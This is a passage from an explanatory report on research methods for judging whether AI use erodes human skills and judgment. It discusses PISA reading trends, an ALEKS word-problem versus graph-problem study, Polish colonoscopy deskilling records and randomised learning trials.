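Even a sample of non-users who matched the users in every other way would have had some indirect exposure to AI, for example through AI search summaries. EMARKETER's *Most consumers are seeing AI summaries in search results* cites a Pew analysis of browsing records from 900 adults, which found that 58% had visited a search page with an AI summary in March 2025.

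AI-written text also appears where readers do not expect it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. A detection program classified 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, and only seven disclosed any AI use. The 9.1% is uncertain because detectors make mistakes, but a person who reads several newspaper articles a day has probably read AI text without knowing it. Doctors and scientists encounter it too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of word frequencies which implies that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research.

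Some of chatbots' habits may then pass from person to person. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. They compared how often speakers used words that chatbots overuse, such as "surpass", "boast" and "align", before and after 2022. On average, speakers used these words roughly 23% more often after 2022, while their use of comparison synonyms barely changed. The researchers leave open whether AI caused the increase or the language was changing anyway.

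*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger case for a causal link. It compares each word studied with a synthetic control, a mix of words that ChatGPT does not favour, weighted so that its frequency closely followed the studied word's before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more frequent than its control 13 to 18 months after the release. It later fell below the control, perhaps because people had started to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than their controls.

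The same team ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

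This is evidence that chatbots can change how people speak afterwards, but not that they have changed the speech of people who never use them. Neither podcast study separated users from non-users, and hosts of technology podcasts are probably heavy users. Yakura and colleagues show the change spreading to people without direct contact, but only in a computer simulation. Picking up a word is also a much smaller change than becoming worse at weighing evidence. The podcast studies make indirect exposure plausible, but they don't show whether it affects accuracy or by how much.

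### Which way indirect exposure biases the comparison

Whether non-users' indirect exposure to AI is a problem depends on which baseline the claim needs. If it is *J*(0), which removes only people's own use of AI, the exposure is a problem only if it differs from what users would have had without using AI themselves, and it probably does. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that in August 2025, 62% of adults under 30 said they often saw such summaries, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Standardising by age would remove some of this difference.

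The bias is more serious for a claim about a whole society. Suppose everyone would score 72% in a world without AI, indirect exposure lowers each person's score by 2 points, and using AI lowers it by a further 3. Non-users then score 70% and users 67%. The gap between them is 3 points, although users have lost 5 points and non-users 2.

If indirect exposure and personal use affect accuracy in the same direction, the comparison therefore understates the total effect, whether harmful or beneficial. But the two could act in opposite directions. For example, AI summaries might make people slightly better informed, while relying on a chatbot deprives them of practice. If indirect exposure adds 1 percentage point to accuracy and personal use subtracts 3, non-users score 73% and users 70%. The gap is again 3 points, but users are only 2 points below the 72% they would have scored if AI did not exist.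 Researchers should not call the gap between users and non-users a minimum estimate of the harm unless they have ruled out such opposing effects.

### Light users, former users and people without access

Researchers who cannot find enough comparable non-users can instead compare heavy users with light users, who are easier to find and probably have more in common with heavy users. This comparison estimates the effect of using AI a lot instead of a little, so it will miss any harm that occurs in the first few months or at low levels of use. The PISA results also give reason to doubt that light and heavy users differ only in how much they use AI, since the lightest users scored worse than moderate ones.

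Former users are less likely than other non-users to have been uninterested in AI from the start. But their reason for stopping may be related to their judgment. Someone who gave up a chatbot after catching its mistakes is probably better than average at catching mistakes. Their past use may also still affect them, in which case comparing them with current users will understate a lasting decline. A team that recruits former users should ask how much they used AI, when they stopped and why. If those who stopped long ago score higher than those who stopped recently, people may be regaining lost skills, though the two groups could also have differed from the start.

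In places where few people use AI, non-use depends less on individual preference, but these places differ from others in many other ways. Japan, where non-use among pupils is far more common than in Vietnam, scored 538 in science, compared with 457 for Vietnam. The two countries differ so much in wealth and schooling that the 81-point gap cannot reasonably be attributed entirely to chatbots. Singapore and Korea, which the OECD contrasts with low-use Japan and Estonia, also score above 520. Within a country, areas with little access to AI are often poor, and people there may score lower for other reasons.

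Workplaces that forbid AI are more promising, because a rule decides who uses it. Suppose one hospital bans AI assistance for reading X-rays and a similar hospital nearby has used it for three years. The radiologists at the first hospital may use chatbots at home, but almost none of that use is relevant to reading X-rays, and they did not individually choose to avoid the assistant. Whether the two groups are comparable still depends on the reason for the ban. If the hospital banned AI because of a dispute over a software contract, the staff could well be comparable. If it banned AI because its doctors had been making too many errors, the ban is a sign of poor performance, like the phone bans in PISA.

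Researchers also need to know whether people obey a ban on AI. The Star reports that New York City has banned AI tools for elementary and middle school pupils this school year. Those pupils can still use a chatbot for homework, so comparing them with pupils elsewhere would measure the effect of the ban, which may be much smaller than the effect of never using AI. Comparisons with professions that have long-standing bans are also difficult, because people who dislike AI may choose to work in them. The best comparison is between people in the same profession, some at an employer that bans AI and others at one that allows it, who all took their jobs before either employer had an AI policy.

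### How large a hidden difference would have to be

Whichever comparison group researchers choose, some difference may remain unmeasured. In a sensitivity analysis, they calculate how large such a difference would have to be to explain the whole gap. The simplest version uses the same arithmetic as the example of the sceptics. If people with some trait score *g* points higher than people without it, and the trait is found in a share *q*₀ of non-users and *q*₁ of users, the resulting bias is

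*g* × (*q*₀ − *q*₁).

In the earlier example, non-users scored 71% and daily users 68%. A trait that raises scores by 4 points could explain that 3-point gap only if it were 75 percentage points more common among non-users, which is hard to believe. A trait that raises scores by 10 points would need to be only 30 percentage points more common.

Researchers can judge what is plausible by using traits they have measured as benchmarks. For PISA, Schleicher reports that pupils whose families ask about their school day at least about once a week score 26 points higher after adjustment, in addition to the 28 points for believing that intelligence can improve. The table shows how much more common each trait would have to be among non-users to explain a gap of 20 points. The last row uses the 160-point difference between the stronger and weaker halves of pupils.

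| Trait | Associated difference in science score | Extra share needed among non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Family asks about the school day | 26 points | 77 percentage points |
| Belief that intelligence can improve | 28 points | 71 percentage points |
| Being in the stronger half before using AI | about 160 points | about 13 percentage points |

Neither of the first two traits could plausibly explain the gap alone. The share of pupils who believe that intelligence can improve would have to differ by 71 points between users and non-users, which is almost impossible when 69% of pupils in OECD countries believe it. But prior ability could easily explain the gap, because it would be enough for 56% of non-users and 44% of users to come from the stronger half of pupils. Without a measure of ability from before pupils used AI, the PISA comparison is therefore weak evidence either way about whether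 AI has harmed them. It could also hide a real loss if stronger pupils were more likely to take up AI.

This calculation covers one trait at a time, and several traits that each contribute less could add up to the same bias. It also doesn't show whether the trait is unevenly distributed. But it helps researchers justify the limit on selection bias that a bounding argument needs. For example, a team that wants to assume a bias of no more than 2 points can state which traits would break that assumption and how unevenly they would have to be distributed to do so.

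### Tasks that AI use should not affect

Researchers can also check for selection bias directly by adding a task that AI use is unlikely to have affected, which statisticians call a negative control. For example, a team studying how well people evaluate written sources might also ask them to judge ages from photographs, as Caplin and colleagues did, provided that few participants have used AI for anything similar.

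Suppose daily users score 0.3 standard deviations lower than non-users at evaluating sources. If they also score 0.3 lower at judging ages, the most likely explanation is a general difference between the groups, such as lower effort or ability among users, and researchers have little reason to blame AI. If the two groups judge ages equally well, a general difference becomes a less likely explanation. Subtracting one gap from the other to estimate AI's effect would still be risky, because a trait such as education might matter a lot for evaluating sources and hardly at all for judging ages.

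The podcast studies used checks of this kind. Anderson and colleagues used synonyms to show that speakers had not just started using more formal words in general. Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis as though ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no comparable rise in words characteristic of ChatGPT at any of them.

The two teams disagreed about what makes a good control. Anderson and colleagues chose synonyms of the words that chatbots overuse, because people say them in similar situations. Yakura and colleagues excluded the closest synonyms, because ChatGPT might have affected those too. Researchers who study judgment face the same problem. If the control task closely resembles the main one, such as evaluating sources on another subject, AI use has probably affected both, and equal gaps between users and non-users would wrongly suggest selection. If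 the control task is very different, it may not depend on the traits that separate the two groups, and finding no gap would wrongly suggest that there is no selection. Using two or three control tasks, some closer to the main task than others, makes either mistake easier to notice. Researchers should choose these tasks before they see the scores and explain why AI use should not have affected each one.

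## Comparing with records made before AI was common

Comparisons between AI users and non-users are weak mainly because nobody knows how well the users judged before they started. Records from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can provide that baseline for whole groups, and sometimes for the same individuals. They also largely avoid indirect exposure, since hardly anyone in 2021 was reading AI search summaries or memos that colleagues had written with a chatbot. This makes them more suitable than comparisons with today's non-users for claims about a whole society.

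An old score is only part of the baseline, however. If a group averaged *S* before AI, and its average would since have changed by *T* without AI, then

*J*(0) = *S* + *T*.

The records give *S*. Researchers have to estimate *T*, and most disputes over such studies are really about *T*.

### Which records exist

| Records | What people did | When |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds answered questions in reading, mathematics and science | Every three or four years since 2000, most recently in 2022 and 2025 |
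| OECD Survey of Adult Skills | Adults aged 16 to 65 did literacy, numeracy and problem-solving tasks | First round from 2011, second in 2022–23 |
| Norms for ability tests | A reference sample took a test of reasoning, vocabulary or memory | Shortly before each edition of the test came out |
| Good Judgment Project | Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events | 2011–2015 |
| Work and study records | Doctors examined patients, students answered questions on learning platforms | Continuously |

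PISA 2022 is well timed, because most pupils took it before ChatGPT existed. Interviews for the second round of the Survey of Adult Skills started in about September 2022 in most countries and continued into the middle of 2023, so ChatGPT came out partway through. Few respondents can have used it much by then, and an interviewer was with them while they worked, so the round is still a reasonable record of adults before AI. Researchers who have the interview dates can check this by comparing people interviewed before and after the release. The bigger limitation is that the OECD does not yet have a later round to compare it with.

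Test norms have a different weakness, which is that average scores drift over time even without AI. Publishers give each new edition of an ability test to a reference sample and set that sample's average to a fixed value, usually 100. In many countries, average scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and in some they have since fallen. Suppose a group tested in 2025 averages 99 on a test with norms from 2015. The group is 4 points below the expected average if scores would have risen by 3 points without AI, but 2 points above it if they would have fallen by 3.

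Forecasting tournaments are the closest of these archives to everyday judgment. The Good Judgment Project collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers on questions such as whether a named leader would lose office by a certain date, and graded them using the Brier score. Researchers can't reuse those questions because the outcomes are now known, and any new questions they write may be easier or harder than the originals.

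One partial solution is to compare people in both periods with a fixed mechanical rule, such as one that sets the probability of each event to the past frequency of similar events. Suppose forecasters had a Brier score of 0.15 in 2013, when the rule scored 0.25, and 0.18 in 2026, when the rule scored 0.36. Their score got worse, but their error went from 40% below the rule's to 50% below it. This adjustment works only if questions that are hard for the rule are equally hard for people. The volunteers also worked at home for weeks with full internet access. A fair repeat would have to keep forecasters away from AI for as long while still letting them use search engines, which now show AI summaries.

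### How far reading fell beyond its earlier trend

PISA has tested pupils both before and after AI became common, so researchers can calculate *S* and the present score from the same series. The OECD reports that average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics between 2015 and 2025. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts the falls since 2022 at 14 points in reading and 9 in mathematics. Science scores fell by 3 points, which is not statistically significant. Cormann (2026), the OECD's secretary-general, called the 14-point drop the biggest in reading between two PISA rounds so far.

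Half of the fall in reading scores from 2015 to 2025 therefore happened in the last three years, when chatbots also spread. The OECD reports that reading scores have fallen by 25 points since 2018, so by subtraction they fell by about 3 points from 2015 to 2018, 11 from 2018 to 2022 and 14 from 2022 to 2025. Over the same periods, mathematics scores rose by about 2 points, fell by 15, then fell by 9. Rounding could shift each of these figures by a point or so.

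Reading fell by 14 points from 2015 to 2022, or 2 points a year. At that rate, it would have fallen by another 6 points by 2025. It actually fell by another 14, so the excess is 8 points. The size of the excess depends on which earlier period is used.

| Period used for the trend | Reading: expected change, 2022–25 | Reading: excess fall | Mathematics: expected change, 2022–25 | Mathematics: excess fall |
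|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −3 | 11 | +2 | 11 |
| 2015–2022 | −6 | 8 | −6 | 3 |
| 2018–2022 | −8 | 6 | −11 | −2 |

Reading scores fell by more than the trend would suggest, whichever period one uses to calculate it. The excess is 6 to 11 points, which is very roughly a third to a half of a year's progress, as 20 points correspond to about a year of schooling. In mathematics, the result depends on the period. Scores fell by 11 points more than the trend before the pandemic would suggest, but by 2 points less than the trend that includes it. Science shows almost no excess. Scores fell by 3 points, while the OECD's trend line for the decade falls by 7 points, or about 2 points in three years.

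The choice of period depends on how researchers think the pandemic affected pupils, and they cannot settle that question from the scores. A researcher who expected pupils to recover once schools reopened would predict a rise after 2022 and find a larger excess than any in the table. One who thinks the pandemic permanently changed attendance and study habits would prefer the last row.

The OECD's published changes are a more reliable basis for such calculations than subtracting one average from another, because OECD publications and press reports on the 2025 round do not all use the same set of countries. Tes, an education magazine, gives the OECD's reading average for 2022 as 476. For 2025, Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century due to surge in screen time* (2026) gives 466, while the OECD's chapter on performance gives 461, so subtraction produces a fall of either 10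 or 15 points. The OECD's published fall of 14 points compares the same 35 countries in both years. The reading estimates are also less detailed than those for science, because each round concentrates on one subject. According to the OECD's *What is PISA?*, that subject was science in 2025, and reading was last the main subject in 2018.

### Why the excess cannot be assigned to AI

Reading scores in OECD countries peaked around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. Between 2018 and 2022, success rates fell especially on the reading tasks most like judgment, in which pupils had to evaluate a text, reflect on it or combine information from several sources. They fell least on tasks in which pupils had to find a single fact. If this pattern had first appeared in 2025, many people would have attributed it to AI.

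Phones and social media changed over the same period as AI. According to Cormann, the share of pupils who use social media for more than an hour a day has risen by nearly six percentage points since 2022. The share of "hasty readers", who answered simple reading questions quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. Either skimming social media or reading chatbot summaries could produce this habit. The only PISA round between 2018 and 2025 in which pupils had social media but not chatbots was in 2022, and the pandemic complicates that comparison.

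The pandemic does not have a simple relationship with the scores. The pupils tested in 2025 were about 10 or 11 when it began. In the first half of 2020, Sweden kept its schools open and Costa Rica closed them for around 20 weeks, yet reading scores later fell by 21 points in Sweden and did not change significantly in Costa Rica. But the pandemic could have affected scores in ways other than the length of closures. Across OECD countries, the share of fourth-grade pupils who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. The OECD suggests that years of patchy attendance may have weakened pupils' reading and mathematics.

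The science result is the strongest evidence in PISA against a large general decline due to AI. Pupils who avoided AI for specific schoolwork tasks scored about 20 points higher in science than those who used it. If AI caused that whole gap, and half of all pupils used AI in this way, the average would have fallen by about 10 points since 2022, when pupils had no chatbots. It fell by only 3 points, which could be chance. Either something else raised scores by several points, such as recovery from the pandemic, or much of the gap comes from differences that already existed between the two groups. This argument does not apply to reading. AI may well affect reading more than science, because a pupil who asks for a summary skips the practice that the reading test depends on.

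The reading results suggest different things depending on whether pupils are compared by family background or by country. Reading fell by 20 points among socio-economically advantaged pupils and by 4 among disadvantaged ones. Pupils who use no AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families, so this gap is consistent with AI having harmed reading. It is also consistent with better-off families having stopped reading at home, a habit that was already less common in poorer families. Countries show no similar pattern. Reading fell by 13 points in Japan and 12 in Estonia, where relatively few pupils use AI, and by 8 in Singapore and 15 in Korea, where more do. Four countries are too few to rule out an effect of AI, but there is no sign of a large one.

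Pupils may also have tried less hard. In most countries they reported putting less effort into the test in 2025 than in 2022, but their behaviour suggests otherwise. OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* looked for pupils who gave the same answer to every statement in a list even when this meant contradicting themselves, for instance by agreeing both that they were lonely at school and that they made friends there easily. On average, such pupils were somewhat less common in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. Tiredness does not explain the trend, because pupils who took the reading test first, when they were fresh, usually showed an even steeper fall since 2018 than those who took it second.

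The OECD's account of the reading decline covers pupils' attention, classroom discipline, school systems and changing habits at home, and does not list AI as a cause. AI may still have contributed to the excess fall of 6 to 11 points, but any other influence that changed after 2022 could explain it equally well.

### Word problems against graph problems

One way to remove some of these other influences is to find something that they affect just as much as AI's target, but that AI affects less. This is the idea behind difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much the exposed group or task changed, and subtract the change in a less exposed one:

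(exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before).

Comparing Singapore and Korea with Japan and Estonia was a crude version of this, with countries as the groups. Suppose instead that the groups are two kinds of mathematics problem. Students used to take 10 minutes on each kind, and now take 7 on the first and 9.5 on the second. The difference-in-differences is −3 − (−0.5) = −2.5 minutes. If the pandemic, phones or a software update cut half a minute from both kinds, the subtraction removes that effect. The method assumes that without AI, the times for both kinds would have changed by the same amount, which economists call the parallel trends assumption.

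Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, applied this method to ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require students to read and manipulate a plot on the screen. The data covered 3.2 million attempts between 2015 and 2025, by students from fifth grade to college. The researchers adjusted for each topic's usual difficulty and for the general level in each quarter of the year, then estimated how quickly the two kinds of problem diverged after ChatGPT's release.

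Among college students, time spent on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters (95% confidence interval 19.0% to 34.0%). The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. Older students do more work unsupervised, so this pattern is consistent with AI causing the fall.

The 26.9% estimate assumes that the gap grew steadily. When Rismanchian and colleagues modelled a single jump at ChatGPT's release, they got 10.0%, and when they let the change accelerate, they got 42.2%. The trends were also not quite parallel before the release, because college students had been getting slower at word problems relative to graph problems by about 0.7% a quarter. Adjusting for that drift raises the estimated fall to 35.8%, but the researchers note that the drift looked partly cyclical, so extending it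 in a straight line is questionable. The size of the fall is uncertain, but there is little doubt that students started to spend less time on problems that a chatbot can solve.

Students might have spent less time because they had become more efficient, not less able. To check, the researchers examined a mathematics placement test on the same platform. More than 400 US colleges use the test to decide which course a new student may take, and students take it either at home or in a supervised test centre. Response times on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 11.6% at home but did not change under supervision (the interval ran from −3.0% to +3.1%). If students had become generally faster at word problems, times should have fallen in both settings.

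### From odds to percentages

The finding most relevant to unaided judgment is that, relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% over eleven quarters (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.98). Rismanchian and colleagues used 6,698 answers from supervised sessions of the placement test between 2020 and 2025. New students usually take the test once, practise on the platform, then take it again. All the answers were to the one question in 30 that is chosen at random, whereas the software selects most of the others according to how the student is doing.

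A 25% fall in the odds of a right answer means a fall of less than 25% in the share of right answers. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If 70% of answers are right, the odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 1.75, which corresponds to 1.75/2.75 = 64% right, a fall of about 6 percentage points. The size of the fall depends on the starting level.

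| Right answers at the start | After the odds fall by 25% | Fall, with the range from the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 7 points (0.5 to 14) |
| 70% | 64% | 6 points (0.4 to 13) |
| 90% | 87% | 3 points (0.2 to 7) |

The fall could therefore be large enough to worry a mathematics department or too small to notice, and it may not have happened at all. The researchers shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" 1,000 times and counted how often chance alone produced a trend at least as strong. It did so 5.6% of the time when they shuffled all the questions together, and 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. These results fall on either side of the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

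In unsupervised sessions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly instead rose by 85% relative to graph problems, which would take a student from 70% correct to 81%. A college that looked only at its unsupervised results would conclude that its students were improving.

### How much the ALEKS study shows

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no explanation except AI fits both results. The opposite results are good evidence that students use AI in unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that AI use during practice caused the fall under supervision, because the two results could have separate causes. If students had become worse at reading long questions for reasons unrelated to AI, they would do worse on word problems under supervision but could hide this at home by using a chatbot.

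There are two reasons to doubt that alternative. Most students who entered college by 2025 had turned 15 by 2022, before the steepest part of the fall in PISA reading scores. Hastier reading should also have reduced the time students spent on word problems in the test centre, but that time did not fall. AI use during practice is a more convincing explanation, but the study cannot connect the two directly because it has no record of who used AI, and its data on study time and test answers come from different groups of students.

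The study also measures only a *relative* fall, so anything that affects both kinds of problem equally cancels out, including any general effect of AI on students' reasoning. If supervised accuracy had fallen by 10 points on word problems and by 4 on graph problems, and AI had caused all of it, the difference-in-differences estimate would be 6 points. The estimate would be the same if accuracy had stayed level on word problems and risen by 6 points on graph problems. The study's yearly averages suggest that neither happened, since supervised accuracy fell on word problems and stayed roughly flat on graph problems.

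The comparison will be harder to repeat, because AI can now read graphs. A student can give a chatbot a screenshot, and an agent that controls the browser could move the points on a plot. Once students use AI for both kinds of problem, the gap between the two kinds will shrink even if the harm grows. Study time on graph problems stayed stable up to the autumn of 2025, so students probably were not using AI for them on a large scale by then. Rismanchian and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of problem a moving target.

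Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. It is unclear which result would suit the company. A finding that students bypass its lessons reflects poorly on them, but the paper also recommends interactive problems like those on its platform. The researchers disclose these ties and report several checks that weaken their case. Still, outsiders can get the data only on request, and no independent team has confirmed the result yet.

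Even if the result is right, it is about people failing to develop a skill in one subject, not adults losing a skill they already have. The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier looked for that kind of loss in hospital records.

### The Polish colonoscopy records

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system.

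Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Most of them had a lower detection rate after the introduction, so the fall was not due only to one or two poor performers.

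Critics have pointed out that the two groups of patients differed, but the recorded differences do not explain the result. The later group had a higher share of men (45.4% compared with 38.0%), who are more likely to have adenomas, and was slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. The odds of finding an adenoma were 27% lower after AI arrived, and 31% lower when adjusted for sex and age. However, the reason for the visit is unknown for 37% of patients, and a clinic that sees more worried but healthy people will find fewer adenomas even if its doctors are just as skilled.

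A more serious problem is that the study had no comparison clinics. The first period ran from September into late autumn and the second through the winter, during a wave of COVID-19. The season or the pandemic could have lowered the detection rate by changing who came for a colonoscopy or how rushed the doctors were. Data from clinics that had not introduced AI would have allowed a difference-in-differences analysis. If the detection rate at those clinics had also fallen by 4 points that winter, for example, only 2 of the 6 points could be attributed to AI.

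The study also provides little evidence about how long any effect lasts. The doctors had used AI for at most about three months and were still using it on other days, so the fall could be a brief after-effect rather than a lasting loss of skill. Even a brief fall could harm patients whose adenomas were missed.

Omer Ahmad, a specialist at University College London who was not involved in the study, called it the "first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a comment quoted by Scimex. In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the fall but called it "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who can count on AI to spot polyps practise spotting them less and give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing every part of the bowel and judging which growths matter. They consider this harmful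 only if a clinic fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. The study cannot test this idea because it did not measure those other tasks. The argument also concerns only whether a decline matters, and does not settle whether one occurred.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, thought the study might understate the problem because it did not count sessile serrated lesions, which are flatter growths that are harder to see. They also cited an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. Because this was measured while doctors were using AI, it suggests how a habit of looking less could begin, but not that the habit continues when the AI is off.

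In their reply to these letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also noted that the effect could distort trials of AI elsewhere. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors in such trials also use AI on other days, their unaided performance may have dropped, which would make AI look more useful than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they ever use AI, in 22% without it once they are used to it, and in 30% with it. A trial would then report a benefit of 8 points, although the detection rate would be only 2 points higher than before AI arrived.

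### What bans, outages and staggered rollouts can add

Researchers can sometimes use events that change access to AI for reasons unrelated to anyone's ability. Outages are the briefest of these events. When an AI tool fails for an afternoon, everyone who depends on it has to work without it, including people who would never volunteer for an unaided test. In an invented example, an insurer's staff misclassified 8% of claims in 2022, and in 2026 they misclassify 5% with AI and 11% during an outage. If the claims and the staff are comparable, the 3-point increase from 2022 to the outage suggests that the staff's unaided judgment has declined.

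The outage alone would show only that the staff do worse without AI than with it. The insurer also needs its record from before AI was common, to tell whether their unaided judgment has declined, and correct answers for the claims handled that afternoon, which are a small sample. Some staff will have switched to another chatbot, which hides a decline, while others will have been flustered by the failure, which exaggerates one.

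A ban lasts longer and covers more people. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked there for about four weeks. Researchers can again use difference-in-differences, comparing such a country with its neighbours before, during and after a ban. But people can get round a ban by disguising their location or using another product, and a month without AI does not restore the unexposed baseline. At the time of Italy's ban, most Italians had used ChatGPT for a few months at most. A similar ban today would affect people with far more exposure and many more substitutes.

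Staggered rollouts are more useful for estimating a decline. When an organisation introduces AI at different sites on different dates, the sites still waiting show what would have happened without it. The four Polish clinics cannot be compared this way because they all introduced the detector between 25 November and 14 December 2021. If two of them had waited until the following spring, their detection rates that winter would have shown how much of the decline was due to the season.

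Analysts should compare sites that have introduced AI only with sites that have not yet done so. Suppose hospital A introduces AI in January 2024 and hospital B in January 2025, and each loses 2 points of unaided accuracy for every year of use. Both lose 2 points during 2025, so an analyst who uses A as the comparison for B will find no effect. Comparing B with hospital C, which has not yet introduced AI, gives the correct loss of 2 points. Standard statistical software can mix both kinds of comparison in a single estimate. Once every site has introduced AI, the correct comparison is no longer possible.

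The order of the rollout also matters, because a hospital may introduce AI first if its detection rate is already falling or if it has the most capable staff to run a new system. Several years of records from before the rollout help reveal such differences, since detection rates at the early and late sites should have moved in parallel. A manager who can choose the order could prevent this problem by drawing lots.

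## Assigning people at random to work without AI

Researchers can also randomly assign individuals to practise a task with or without AI, then test everyone unaided. Random assignment removes selection bias at the start, but such a trial does not capture the effects of AI use before the trial.

### The three-phase design

The usual design has an unaided test, a period of practice with or without AI, and a second unaided test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 124 US graduates, who solved logic puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Everyone first worked alone for about eight minutes. During the 20 minutes of practice, one group had no AI, and two groups had a button that revealed the correct position of one object. Each click deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Then everyone worked alone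 again.

The first test shows whether the groups began at the same level. The no-AI group shows how much people improve through practice alone. Between the two tests, people with the cheaper AI improved by 1.32 correctly placed objects per minute. That looks like evidence that AI helped them learn, but people without AI improved by 1.95. The estimated effect of cheap AI is therefore

1.32 − 1.95 = −0.63 objects per minute.

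The evidence for this difference is weak, since it passes only a lenient test of significance. The difference came from speed. In the final test, people who had been given the cheaper AI took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group. Accuracy was about the same in all three groups, so a researcher who scored only accuracy would have found no effect.

### Trials that found losses and trials that found gains

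The best-known loss comes from a trial with about 1,000 pupils in Turkish high schools, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Pupils practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or without AI. Those with the plain chatbot did better during practice, but on an exam without AI they scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI, a relative drop like that from 60 marks to 50. The researchers detected no loss among pupils who had used the hint version. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pupils with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had fallen behind.

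Liu and colleagues found losses after much shorter use. In three experiments with 1,222 people in total, participants worked on fractions or reading questions, some of them with a chatbot that already had the solutions. After roughly ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. Participants could skip questions, and their pay did not depend on their answers. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the final questions in all three experiments, by 17, 6 and 13 percentage points. They also skipped more questions. Counting every skipped question as solved would still leave gaps of 8, 3 and 6 points, so skipping can explain at most about half of the loss.

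Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI scored substantially worse on a later test without AI than those who had learned without it. In a longer trial, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students to research a topic for up to two weeks with or without ChatGPT, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests*. Liu and colleagues cite the trial as evidence of a lasting loss.

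Other trials found gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The first result is less secure because some students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules during that test, whereas nobody broke them a week later. Excluding everyone who admitted this reduces the first gain to 0.15 standard deviations.

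The trial closest to professional judgment also found a gain. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, asked medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from 30 scans. One group saw an AI system's assessment of the first 15. Everyone read the last 15 alone, and on these that group was 10 percentage points more accurate than novices who had worked without AI throughout (95% confidence interval 6 to 14). They missed fewer cancers and their positive diagnoses were more reliable, so they had become better at telling the scans apart, rather than just more willing to diagnose cancer.

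In the researchers' other experiment, some novices had AI only during training, before they read the test scans. They were 3 points more accurate than novices without AI, but they seem to have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. They may have been more accurate partly because they were more reluctant to diagnose cancer.

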